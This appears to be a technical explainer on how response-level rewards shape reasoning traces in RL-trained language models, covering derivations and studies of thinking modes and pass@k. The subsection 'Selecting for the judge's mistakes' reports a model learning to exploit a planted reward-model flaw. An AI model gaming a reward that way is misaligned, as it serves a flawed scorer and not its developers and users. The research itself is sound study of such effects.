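A trace can also become improbable without containing a new idea. Rewording a 1,000-token trace so that each token is 1% less probable makes the whole trace about 23,000 times less probable. XPO's bonus depends only on the whole trace's probability, so it rewards this rewording as much as an equally improbable trace that uses a different method of proof. The higher pass@16 scores reported by Li and colleagues show that a bonus on whole responses can help a model solve more problems, but not whether the extra solutions used different methods. Other bonuses, designed for problems with checkable answers, reward varied reasoning more directly.

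## What happens to reasoning when only the response is scored

Training on a score for the response alone still changes the reasoning trace, because the policy generates both as one sequence. Traces that lead to better responses become more common. But two traces that lead to the same response get the same reward, even if one is sound and the other is a lucky guess.

### How the reward reaches the trace

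Suppose the reward r(x, y) depends on the response y but not on the trace z. Leaving out the KL penalty for now, training maximises

J = average of r(x, y) over traces and responses drawn from π(z, y | x)

Three steps give the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters.

1. Write the average as a sum, over every possible trace and response, of π(z, y | x) · r(x, y). Only the first factor depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of r(x, y) · ∇π(z, y | x).
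2. Replace ∇π with π · ∇log π, which is the same quantity. The sum is then an average again, of r(x, y) · ∇log π(z, y | x), and a developer can estimate it by sampling.
3. Split the log-probability into one term for each token:

∇J = average of r(x, y) · [ sum over trace tokens of ∇log π(z_t | x, z_<t) + sum over response tokens of ∇log π(y_s | x, z, y_<s) ]

The same reward multiplies every token's term in the gradient. In a 1,000-token trace, the sentence with the decisive idea gets the same credit as a digression or an arithmetic slip. Subtracting an expected score b from the reward, as GRPO does, still assigns one number to the whole sequence.

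Scoring only the response still favours reasoning that works, because training averages over many samples. The average credit for a trace z is V(z) − b, where V(z) is the average reward of the responses that could follow it and b is the baseline. A harmless digression appears in both good and bad attempts, so its credit roughly cancels out. But any single sample is noisy, and a faulty trace that happens to end in the right answer gets full credit.

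DPO has the same property. The gap h between the log-ratios of the two sequences is the gap for the traces plus the gap for the responses. If each trace has 950 tokens and each response has 50, 95% of the terms in h come from the traces, which were not shown to the judge.

### The odds that training preserves

With the KL penalty restored, the earlier derivation of the best policy applies to the trace and response together:

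π_opt(z, y | x) = π_ref(z, y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Now take two traces, z₁ and z₂, that lead to the same response. The exponential factor is the same for both and cancels:

π_opt(z₁, y | x) / π_opt(z₂, y | x) = π_ref(z₁, y | x) / π_ref(z₂, y | x)

Suppose the reference model guesses a correct answer 20 times for every time it derives it properly. The ideal policy gives that answer more often, but the ratio of guesses to proper derivations is still 20 to 1. The ratio also stays the same if guessing and deriving lead to different responses that earn the same reward.

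The KL divergence has two parts. One measures how far the distribution of responses has moved, and the other measures how far the distribution of traces behind each response has moved. Changing the distribution of traces behind a response increases the KL penalty without increasing the reward, so the ideal policy leaves that distribution unchanged.

*BRiTE* (Zhong, Yin et al., 2025) derives an optimum of the same form, but its reward also depends on the trace. The factors for z₁ and z₂ can then differ, so training can change their relative odds.

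### A worked example with three routes

Suppose a model can approach a problem in three ways, each covering many traces. A good response gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. With β = 0.25, the formula multiplies the probability of every good response by exp(4), about 54.6, before rescaling.

| Route | Share before | Chance of a good response before | Share at the optimum | Chance of a good response at the optimum |
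|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 69.2% | 97.3% |
| B | 29% | 40% | 28.7% | 97.3% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| All routes | 100% | 40.5% | 100% | 97.4% |

The share of good responses rises from 40.5% to about 97%, yet the model approaches the problem in almost the same way as before. A and B were equally successful, so the odds between them stay at about 2.4 to 1. C worked more than twice as often, so the reward raises its share, but only from 1% to 2.2%.

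Lowering β doesn't change this. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference model with all its bad responses removed. Good responses have a total probability of 0.405 under the reference model, and C accounts for 0.009 of that, so its share can never exceed 2.2%. At β = 0.25, using C every time would incur a KL penalty of β ln(100), or 1.15, which is more than the largest possible reward. Keeping the successful versions of A and B incurs a much smaller penalty.

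All this assumes that training can make A succeed 97% of the time, by making its successful traces more common and its failed ones rarer. Sometimes it can't, for example if A ends in a guess that training can't improve. If the policy can only choose between routes with fixed success rates, the best policy at β = 0.25 uses C 6.9% of the time and succeeds only 43.5% of the time. At β = 0.05, it uses C 99.6% of the time. So a response-level reward can replace one way of reasoning with another, and it does so most strongly when training can't make the familiar way succeed more often.

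C's 90% success rate also can't affect training until C is sampled, and a group of eight samples has a 92% chance of containing no C.

### How real training departs from the optimum

A rare route gains share slowly even when it succeeds more often than the others. In a simple policy with one adjustable score for each route, the average push on a route's score is its share times the difference between its success rate and the overall rate. For C, that is 0.01 × 0.495, or about 0.005. If C had a 10% share, the push would be about nine times as strong. A run that ends early may therefore leave C well below even the modest share it would have at the optimum.

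Chance also affects how often the policy uses routes that the reward doesn't distinguish between. A and B work equally well, but a group of eight samples contains no successful B 37% of the time, compared with 7% for A. Many updates therefore reinforce only A. These gains and losses nearly cancel on average, but they may not cancel in a single run, and a route that becomes rare by chance gets fewer opportunities to recover. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the original odds, but it is often weak in practice. Two of the studies below set its coefficient to 0.001.

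Because all prompts share the same parameters, training can reinforce a rare way of reasoning if it helps on many of them. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran GRPO for one pass over 7,560 prompts, with eight samples for each. In that run, a general habit found in 1% of samples, such as checking a draft against the request, would appear about 600 times. An idea that suits only one prompt, with the same 1% chance per sample, would probably never appear, because the model gets only eight attempts at that prompt. Response-level training is therefore much better suited to spreading general habits than to finding the unusual idea that a particular problem needs.

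Meta described selection of this kind when it released Llama 3 in 2024. According to the announcement, quoted in *How RLHF works, part 2* from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, the model sometimes produced the right reasoning trace for a hard question but couldn't select it, and training on preference rankings taught it to do so. The quoted passage includes no measurements. Interconnects also warns that such accounts attribute too much agency to a computation.

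### What preference pairs without traces can teach

Most preference datasets contain responses and labels but no reasoning. To learn about reasoning directly from such a pair, training would have to raise the total probability of the winning response over every trace that could lead to it. The gradient of that total is

∇log π(y | x) = average of ∇log π(z, y | x) over traces drawn from π(z | x, y)

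This average is over the traces the policy would have written, given that it produced response y. Sampling them is hard because the policy writes the trace before the response, so it can't directly generate traces conditioned on y. Zhong and colleagues call this distribution intractable and train a model to approximate it. They reward that model for traces that, together with the known correct answer, are probable under the original model, then fine-tune the original model on the resulting traces.

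This raised Gemma-2-9B-it's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 37.3% to 50.5%. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful traces reached 47.5%, and fine-tuning on human-written reasoning reached 41.5%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained only 1.7 points. Both models learned from questions with known answers, which are more informative than a preference between two imperfect responses.

If a developer runs DPO on response pairs without reasoning traces, the model learns to give the preferred response straight after the prompt. Its reasoning may still change, since the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the response, but the data doesn't specify how it should change. The pairs also don't show whether the preferred response came from better reasoning or only from better wording.

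Such preference pairs are more useful for training a reward model, which can then score the responses that the policy writes after its own traces. The preference data influence reasoning indirectly, because training reinforces the traces that lead to high-scoring responses.

Another option is to store the traces with the responses and apply the DPO loss to both, which Zhong and colleagues call latent DPO. This provides a training signal for the traces, but only for those in the fixed dataset.

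### A judge that reads only the response

In *Thinking LLMs*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to think usefully without feedback on its thoughts. They used iterative DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which normally answers directly. In each round, the model generated eight outputs for each of 5,000 new instructions, writing its thoughts before the response each time. A reward model scored only the responses, but the training pairs included the thoughts as well.

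A second copy of the model was trained in the same way to respond directly, without a separate thinking stage. The thoughts came from one of two prompts. The generic prompt left their content open, while the specific one asked for a draft and an evaluation of it. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores with the main reward model and instructions.

| Round | Direct response | Generic thoughts | Specific thoughts |
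|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Before training, thinking made the model worse. After two rounds of training it helped, even though the judge never saw the thoughts. The headline difference of 4.1 points compares each method's best round. After the fourth round, the lead was about 2 points, and the version that answered directly, without thinking, had also made most of the improvement over the starting model.

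GPT-4 also preferred the thinking model's responses to the direct model's on tasks that don't obviously require reasoning, such as marketing, health and translation. On school mathematics, however, training made both versions worse, and the thinking version did worse than the direct one. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics. A response-level reward can select traces only for qualities that the judge recognises in the response, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a judge able to check the mathematical answers would help.

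After four rounds, the thoughts had also become 61% shorter with the generic prompt and 30% shorter with the specific one. Nothing in the reward directly favoured short thoughts, so either shorter thoughts led to better responses or the shortening was a side effect of finite training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The scoring did depend on the trace when a program couldn't separate the thoughts from the response, because those outputs went into the training pairs as losers.

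### Thinking and non-thinking models compared

Bhaskar and colleagues report a broader comparison of 40 training runs. In their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the policy writes a trace and a response to an ordinary chat prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores only the response.

Most runs began with supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's real reasoning traces weren't available, so the researchers asked it to write a plan before each response. For every thinking model, they also trained a control on the same responses with the plans removed, using the same algorithm and reward model. Other runs skipped the fine-tuning and started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text.

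They tested DPO, PPO and GRPO. The starting model generated all the DPO responses before training began, so DPO was a single offline round on the model's own samples, although the paper calls it on-policy. Each cell below gives the average over seven benchmarks, first for the control and then for the thinking model.

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
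| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 28.3 / 31.2 | 34.5 / 36.3 | 36.5 / 39.0 | 40.5 / 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 29.0 / 33.0 | 33.7 / 37.4 | 36.8 / 39.3 | 38.7 / 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 36.2 / 37.8 | 40.0 / 43.0 | 45.5 / 48.5 | 45.1 / 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 32.0 / 34.1 | 34.5 / 37.9 | 38.5 / 42.2 | 40.0 / 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not fine-tuned | 3.4 / 1.4 | 6.8 / 4.3 | 23.2 / 25.6 | 25.4 / 28.7 |
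| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 11.9 / 10.6 | 21.6 / 22.9 | 8.3 / 10.0 | 33.5 / 36.4 |

The thinking model scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was DPO on the Llama base model without fine-tuning. GRPO usually gave the highest scores, but the advantage from thinking varied little between algorithms.

The fine-tuned thinking models were already 1.6 to 4.0 points ahead before preference training because they had copied Gemini's plans, so not all of that advantage came from the response-level reward. All three algorithms then widened the lead for the two instruct models and narrowed it for the two base models.

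The runs without fine-tuning give clearer evidence, since those models had no plans to copy. Prompting them to think lowered their scores at first, by 2.0 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen. After GRPO, the thinking models were ahead by 3.3 and 2.9 points. They had evidently learned to make better use of the trace, even though it wasn't scored.

In another test that supports this, cutting the fine-tuned Llama model's thinking short at 127 tokens lowered its average score from 42.1 to 37.0. Forcing an early stop may also disrupt the model, so the missing text probably accounts for only part of the drop.

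Thinking had little benefit on MATH-500, a smaller set of the competition problems. After GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% with thinking and 50.6% without. The controls without thinking could still show their working in the response, so the mathematics results compare reasoning before the response with reasoning in it.

#### How the plans changed

Bhaskar and colleagues examined how training had changed the traces by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning and after GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini listed the characteristics of each model's plans and then judged, for 1,024 prompts, which plan showed each characteristic more strongly.

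The fine-tuned model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and work through a checklist. After GRPO, the model more often listed the constraints in the request and grouped related ideas before planning the details. It also went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. In a separate run on the Llama base model, traces became longer during training, but in *Thinking LLMs* they became shorter. Both studies scored only the response, so that choice alone doesn't determine whether traces get longer or shorter.

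These changes fit the idea that training spreads general habits that lead to better responses. But a language model identified the habits, and the researchers say they can't tell how much training strengthened existing traits and how much it taught new ones. They also didn't check whether each habit caused better responses or just became more common as responses improved.

#### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

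A flawed reward model also shapes the trace. In one test, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward of any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 updates, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained the word, compared with 19% of the control's. By update 100, the rate was about 95% for both. This was a single pair of runs, but it suggests that thinking can help a policy find a flaw in its reward sooner.

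Letting the reward model read the trace as well as the response lowered the fine-tuned Llama model's average score from 42.1 to 36.4. The researchers suggest that the reward model wasn't calibrated for internal reasoning. The result provides little evidence about judges trained to evaluate such reasoning.

### How a correctness reward brings back a thinking mode

Some recent models have two modes. In thinking mode they write a long trace before answering, while in non-thinking mode the prompt template inserts an empty trace and they answer directly. Developers sometimes train such models in non-thinking mode on problems with known answers and report better reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, investigated where the improvement comes from.

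They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with a verifiable reward for a correct final answer. They then tested the models in non-thinking mode on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trace stayed empty, so any working appeared in the response itself, and the reward ignored it. The 8-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

| | Non-thinking, before training | Non-thinking, after training | Thinking mode, before training |
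|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Average length in tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words such as "wait" per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column cover all three model sizes. The smaller models also wrote longer responses with more of these words as they became more accurate. The researchers measured how much more probable each response was under the original model's thinking prompt than under its non-thinking prompt. By this measure, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's responses were more like thinking than the original model's non-thinking responses in 94% of comparisons.

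Zhu and colleagues intervened in the model directly to test whether the old thinking mode caused the improvement, since a resemblance alone doesn't show that it did. In one test, they multiplied the change that training had made to the model's parameters, without further training. Accuracy rose as high as 72%, just short of the original model's 74% in thinking mode. At that setting, half of the responses contained the marker that normally closes a trace, although the template had already closed it. The researchers chose the multiplier using the same 90 problems on which they measured accuracy, so the 72% is probably an overestimate.

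In another test, they found a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that distinguish the two modes. As the trained model generated responses, they replaced its activations along these directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain from training. Replacing activations along eight other prominent directions removed 22% of the gain. Each figure comes from only 180 responses, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

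The training signal may explain why this happens. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 256 questions from the original model and arranged them in groups of five, as in training. Within a group, correct responses resembled thinking slightly more than wrong ones did, ranking 3 percentile points higher on average. One update on these responses moved the model's activations a little towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the credit among the responses in each group, the movement was smaller and in the opposite direction.

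In terms of the three routes, the model seldom uses reflective working in non-thinking mode, but this route succeeds slightly more often. Over many updates, a small advantage can change the model's style considerably. Here, the model had already learned the better route in its thinking mode, so training only had to make it more likely to use that route in non-thinking mode. The experiment doesn't show how a model without a thinking mode would acquire one, and it leaves about a quarter of the gain unexplained.

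## Whether response-level rewards extend or narrow what a model can solve

Training on response-level rewards makes correct answers more common. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Average accuracy rises in both cases, so researchers also count how many problems a model can solve when it gets many attempts at each.

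### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before this training, solves the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.90 and lowers the second to 0.

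| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, average pass@k | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Trained model, average pass@k | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the seventh. The trained model is therefore better for someone who reads only the first answer, while the base model is better for someone who can check 128 answers automatically, because it will probably solve the second problem at least once.

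In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k samples would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 correct samples out of 128, pass@16 is about 0.33. If k equals n, one success is enough to count the problem as solved. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 then passes at k = 256 about 63% of the time, so two tests of the same model can disagree about which hard problems it can solve.

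### Evidence that training narrows the range

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. These rewards come from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a unit test.

Their mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and included Llama-3.1-8B and several versions of Qwen2.5. The tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME competition. The team also tested two models trained to write code and one trained on geometry problems with images.

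In all three areas, the trained models did better than the base models with one attempt. The base models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds, depending on the model and the test. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

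| Updates | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 updates, when pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 updates, accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. By the end, the trained model could solve about 43 fewer of those problems in 256 attempts than the base model.

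The abstract's claim that base models score higher when k is large has exceptions in the paper's own results. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly outscored the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three did so on the held-out problems.

The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one part of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

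A correct answer in mathematics can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and, excluding one ambiguous case, to 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. The curves also crossed for code, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from a stronger model's reasoning traces scored clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Since the same base model could learn more from those traces, the limit seems to lie in what the policy can discover from its own samples.

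### Problems that never produce a correct sample

Since GRPO gets no signal from a group with equal scores, it can't learn directly from a problem that the policy always fails. In full, the credit for sample i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every sample fails, every A_i is 0. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the problem then contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward.

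Almost the same difficulty arises when successes are rare. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight samples contain no success. Such a group can't reinforce the correct solution or counteract updates that make it less likely. Those updates can come from easier problems, because all problems share the same parameters. This is one way the success rate on the second problem in the example could fall from 0.02 to almost zero.

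When Yue and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but, contrary to what one might expect, made pass@128 much lower.

### Whether training can leave the base model's support

In the formula for the ideal policy, a response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. This seems to justify the stronger claim that training can never give a model a solution outside the base model's support, which is the set of responses with non-zero probability.

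The argument is valid, but it rules out almost nothing. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so its support includes almost any text, even proofs that nobody has found. (Some tokens do get zero probability if a developer discards the least likely ones at each step, which is a common sampling setting.) Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even sampling tokens at random would produce a correct solution. Their claim is about practical values of k, such as 128 or 1,024.

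Training can expand the set of problems that a model can solve within such a budget. Suppose a hard problem takes five unusual decisions, and the base model makes each one with probability 0.05. If the decisions are independent, a full solution appears on average once in 3.2 million attempts, and pass@256 is about 0.008%. Training on this problem alone would almost certainly never produce a reward. But if each decision also helps on some easier problem, training on those easier problems can make each decision more common. Once all five have a probability of 0.5, the full solution appears on average once in 32 attempts.

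Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's ways of reasoning were already present in the base model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was in the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the base model already contained these ways of reasoning.

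Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide the ones that matter. If five tokens in a 1,000-token response each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1, the perplexity rises by only about 3.5%, but the whole response becomes a million billion times less likely.

### Longer and more varied training

For response-level rewards to extend what a model can solve, training would need to cover many kinds of problem and last long enough for useful decisions to spread. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, claims that such training does expand what a model can solve.

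NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training ran in stages for about 16,000 GPU-hours. When progress stalled or scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the KL penalty would stop holding the policy near its starting point. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains alone don't show whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

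*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL with its base model at many values of k. On puzzles that ask for a colouring of a graph, the results were:

| Puzzle | Base model, pass@1 | ProRL, pass@1 | Attempts at which the base model reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.14 | 1.00 | 64 |
| Hard | 0.12 | 0.96 | 2,048 |
| 15 vertices | 0.10 | 1.00 | 512 |

The paper classes these puzzles as cases of expansion, but the base model solves all of them given enough attempts. Training still made a large practical difference, cutting the attempts needed from hundreds or thousands to one or two. A version with 20 vertices gives better evidence of a new ability. The base model scored 0.000 with one attempt and with two, while ProRL scored 0.881 and 0.980. *The Invisible Leash* also lists tasks on which ProRL's range shrank, so longer training doesn't extend it on every task.

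The range of problems a model can solve can also grow early in training and then stop growing. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Most of the other models studied in this debate have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so this result is some evidence that the early gain isn't confined to small models.

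A model's average score can stay flat while the set of problems it solves changes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. Part of this turnover must be chance, because a model with a constant success rate of 1 in 500 on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts in one test and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next.

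Chance is a less likely explanation for the results of the paper's second experiment. The researchers grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and trained on one group at a time. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both tests, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it. Eight failures don't rule out a later success, so the model probably produced correct samples for some of the unsolved problems during training. The choice of training problems seems to matter as much as the length of training.

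Narrowing still appears in recent models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. This result is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because if the test had 30 problems, as one year of AIME does, the drop in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

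### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Pass@k also counts correct answers that come from bad reasoning. Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly in 2% of attempts, but only a tenth of those answers come from sound reasoning. Its pass@128 is 0.92. If an attempt counts only when the reasoning is also correct, pass@128 drops to 0.23.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, call this stricter measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with verifiable rewards. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each trace several times, and reported results under three rules, which required approval from at least one check, a majority of checks, or all of them.

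The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. The trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

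The paper also proves that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average. Let s be the share of samples with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and b the chance that unsound reasoning does. For large groups, the average credit is

(1 − s)(a − b)/σ for sound reasoning and −s(a − b)/σ for unsound reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With s = 0.1, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, these come to about +1.42 and −0.16. The result requires a to be larger than b, which fails if the model has a shortcut that often gives the right answer. It also says nothing about problems for which the policy never produces sound reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the argument about groups with no correct sample.

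The disagreement over how often base models guess is harder to resolve. Yue and colleagues read the traces by hand and found sound solutions to most of the hard problems that the base model had solved, but they checked only a handful of problems on AIME. Wen and colleagues covered far more attempts but used an imperfect judge, a distilled reasoning model that might score traces like its own more highly and so favour the trained model. Code should settle the matter because guessing hardly works there, but the evidence conflicts. Yue and colleagues saw the crossing in their code experiments, whereas Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *AceReason-Nemotron*, whose trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench.

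Wen and colleagues also repeated the training run and tracked the reasoning traces. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first updates. But after 180 training steps, when the model nearly always answered most of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Because the reward couldn't detect these flaws, it provided almost no further training signal on those questions. Scoring the individual reasoning steps is one way to address this.

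### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

If the difficulty is that some problems never produce a correct sample, a developer can supply one. Cai and colleagues do this in rounds:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem and record when the first correct one appears.
2. Choose 10 problems that the model solves only after many attempts and 10 that it doesn't solve within 256.
3. Have a stronger model write solutions to these 20 problems, and fine-tune the policy on them.
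4. Run GRPO on problems near the limit of what the model can solve, with enough easier ones to keep some rewards coming.

The experiments ran three rounds with each of five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points.

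This is a large gain from about 60 written solutions per model, and it fits the earlier finding that distillation extends a model's range. However, the teacher's traces contain information that a response-level reward doesn't, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can build on a few outside examples, but not how much the model would have improved with the reward alone.

### What changes inside the model

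Pass@k treats a model as a black box. Two studies from autumn 2026 intervened in models to find out what training had changed.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations collected from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and throughout GRPO training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activations down into features that people can often interpret. They used the same one throughout so that each feature kept its meaning across checkpoints.

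The changes were small, gradual and concentrated in about ten features in the late layers. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step, and weakened features for the objects and units in a problem. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so short training had mostly taught the model to write answers in a form the checker could read.

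That finding is relevant to every comparison of pass@1 in which the base model often ignores the answer format. But the gain isn't entirely an artefact of formatting, because accuracy measured regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps.

They also took 29 GSM8K problems that another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got right only after training. The base model failed them when it always chose the most likely token, but it solved each one at least once in 64 random samples. Since 23.5% of its individual samples were correct, these problems were well within its ability, and the test gives little evidence about harder ones.

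### Which decisions change

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, worked with harder problems: 120 from four years of AIME. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO and combined the two as follows:

1. At each position, find the token that each model considers most likely.
2. If the two models agree, sample the next token from the base model.
3. If they disagree, use the trained model's choice.
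4. Continue from the resulting text.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, roughly 250 in an average response, but each one can change everything the base model writes afterwards. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model alone scored 19.3%, so these tokens recovered 90.5% of its gain over the base model.

Simpler explanations for the gain did less well in the same tests:

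| Change to the base model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Start every response with "Alright", as the trained model does | 13.2 |
| Same start, then the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7 |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4 |

Inserting "Wait" at fixed points hurt performance, even though the trained model often uses the word to begin a check. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were words that open a response or signal a pause. Training had apparently taught the model when a check or a different phrase was useful, not just a habit of writing certain words.

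Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution. It sampled whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, which makes likely responses much more dominant. Across three pairs of models, this recovered 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely token. The base and trained models may be able to produce the same solutions, but the base model's probabilities are not enough to determine which ones to favour.

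With more attempts, the familiar crossing returned:

| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The combination beat the trained model at k = 256 by 0.8 to 11.0 points (95% confidence interval), but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Randomly picking one of the two models to write each whole response, with odds set to match the combination's pass@1, gave only 61.5% at k = 256.

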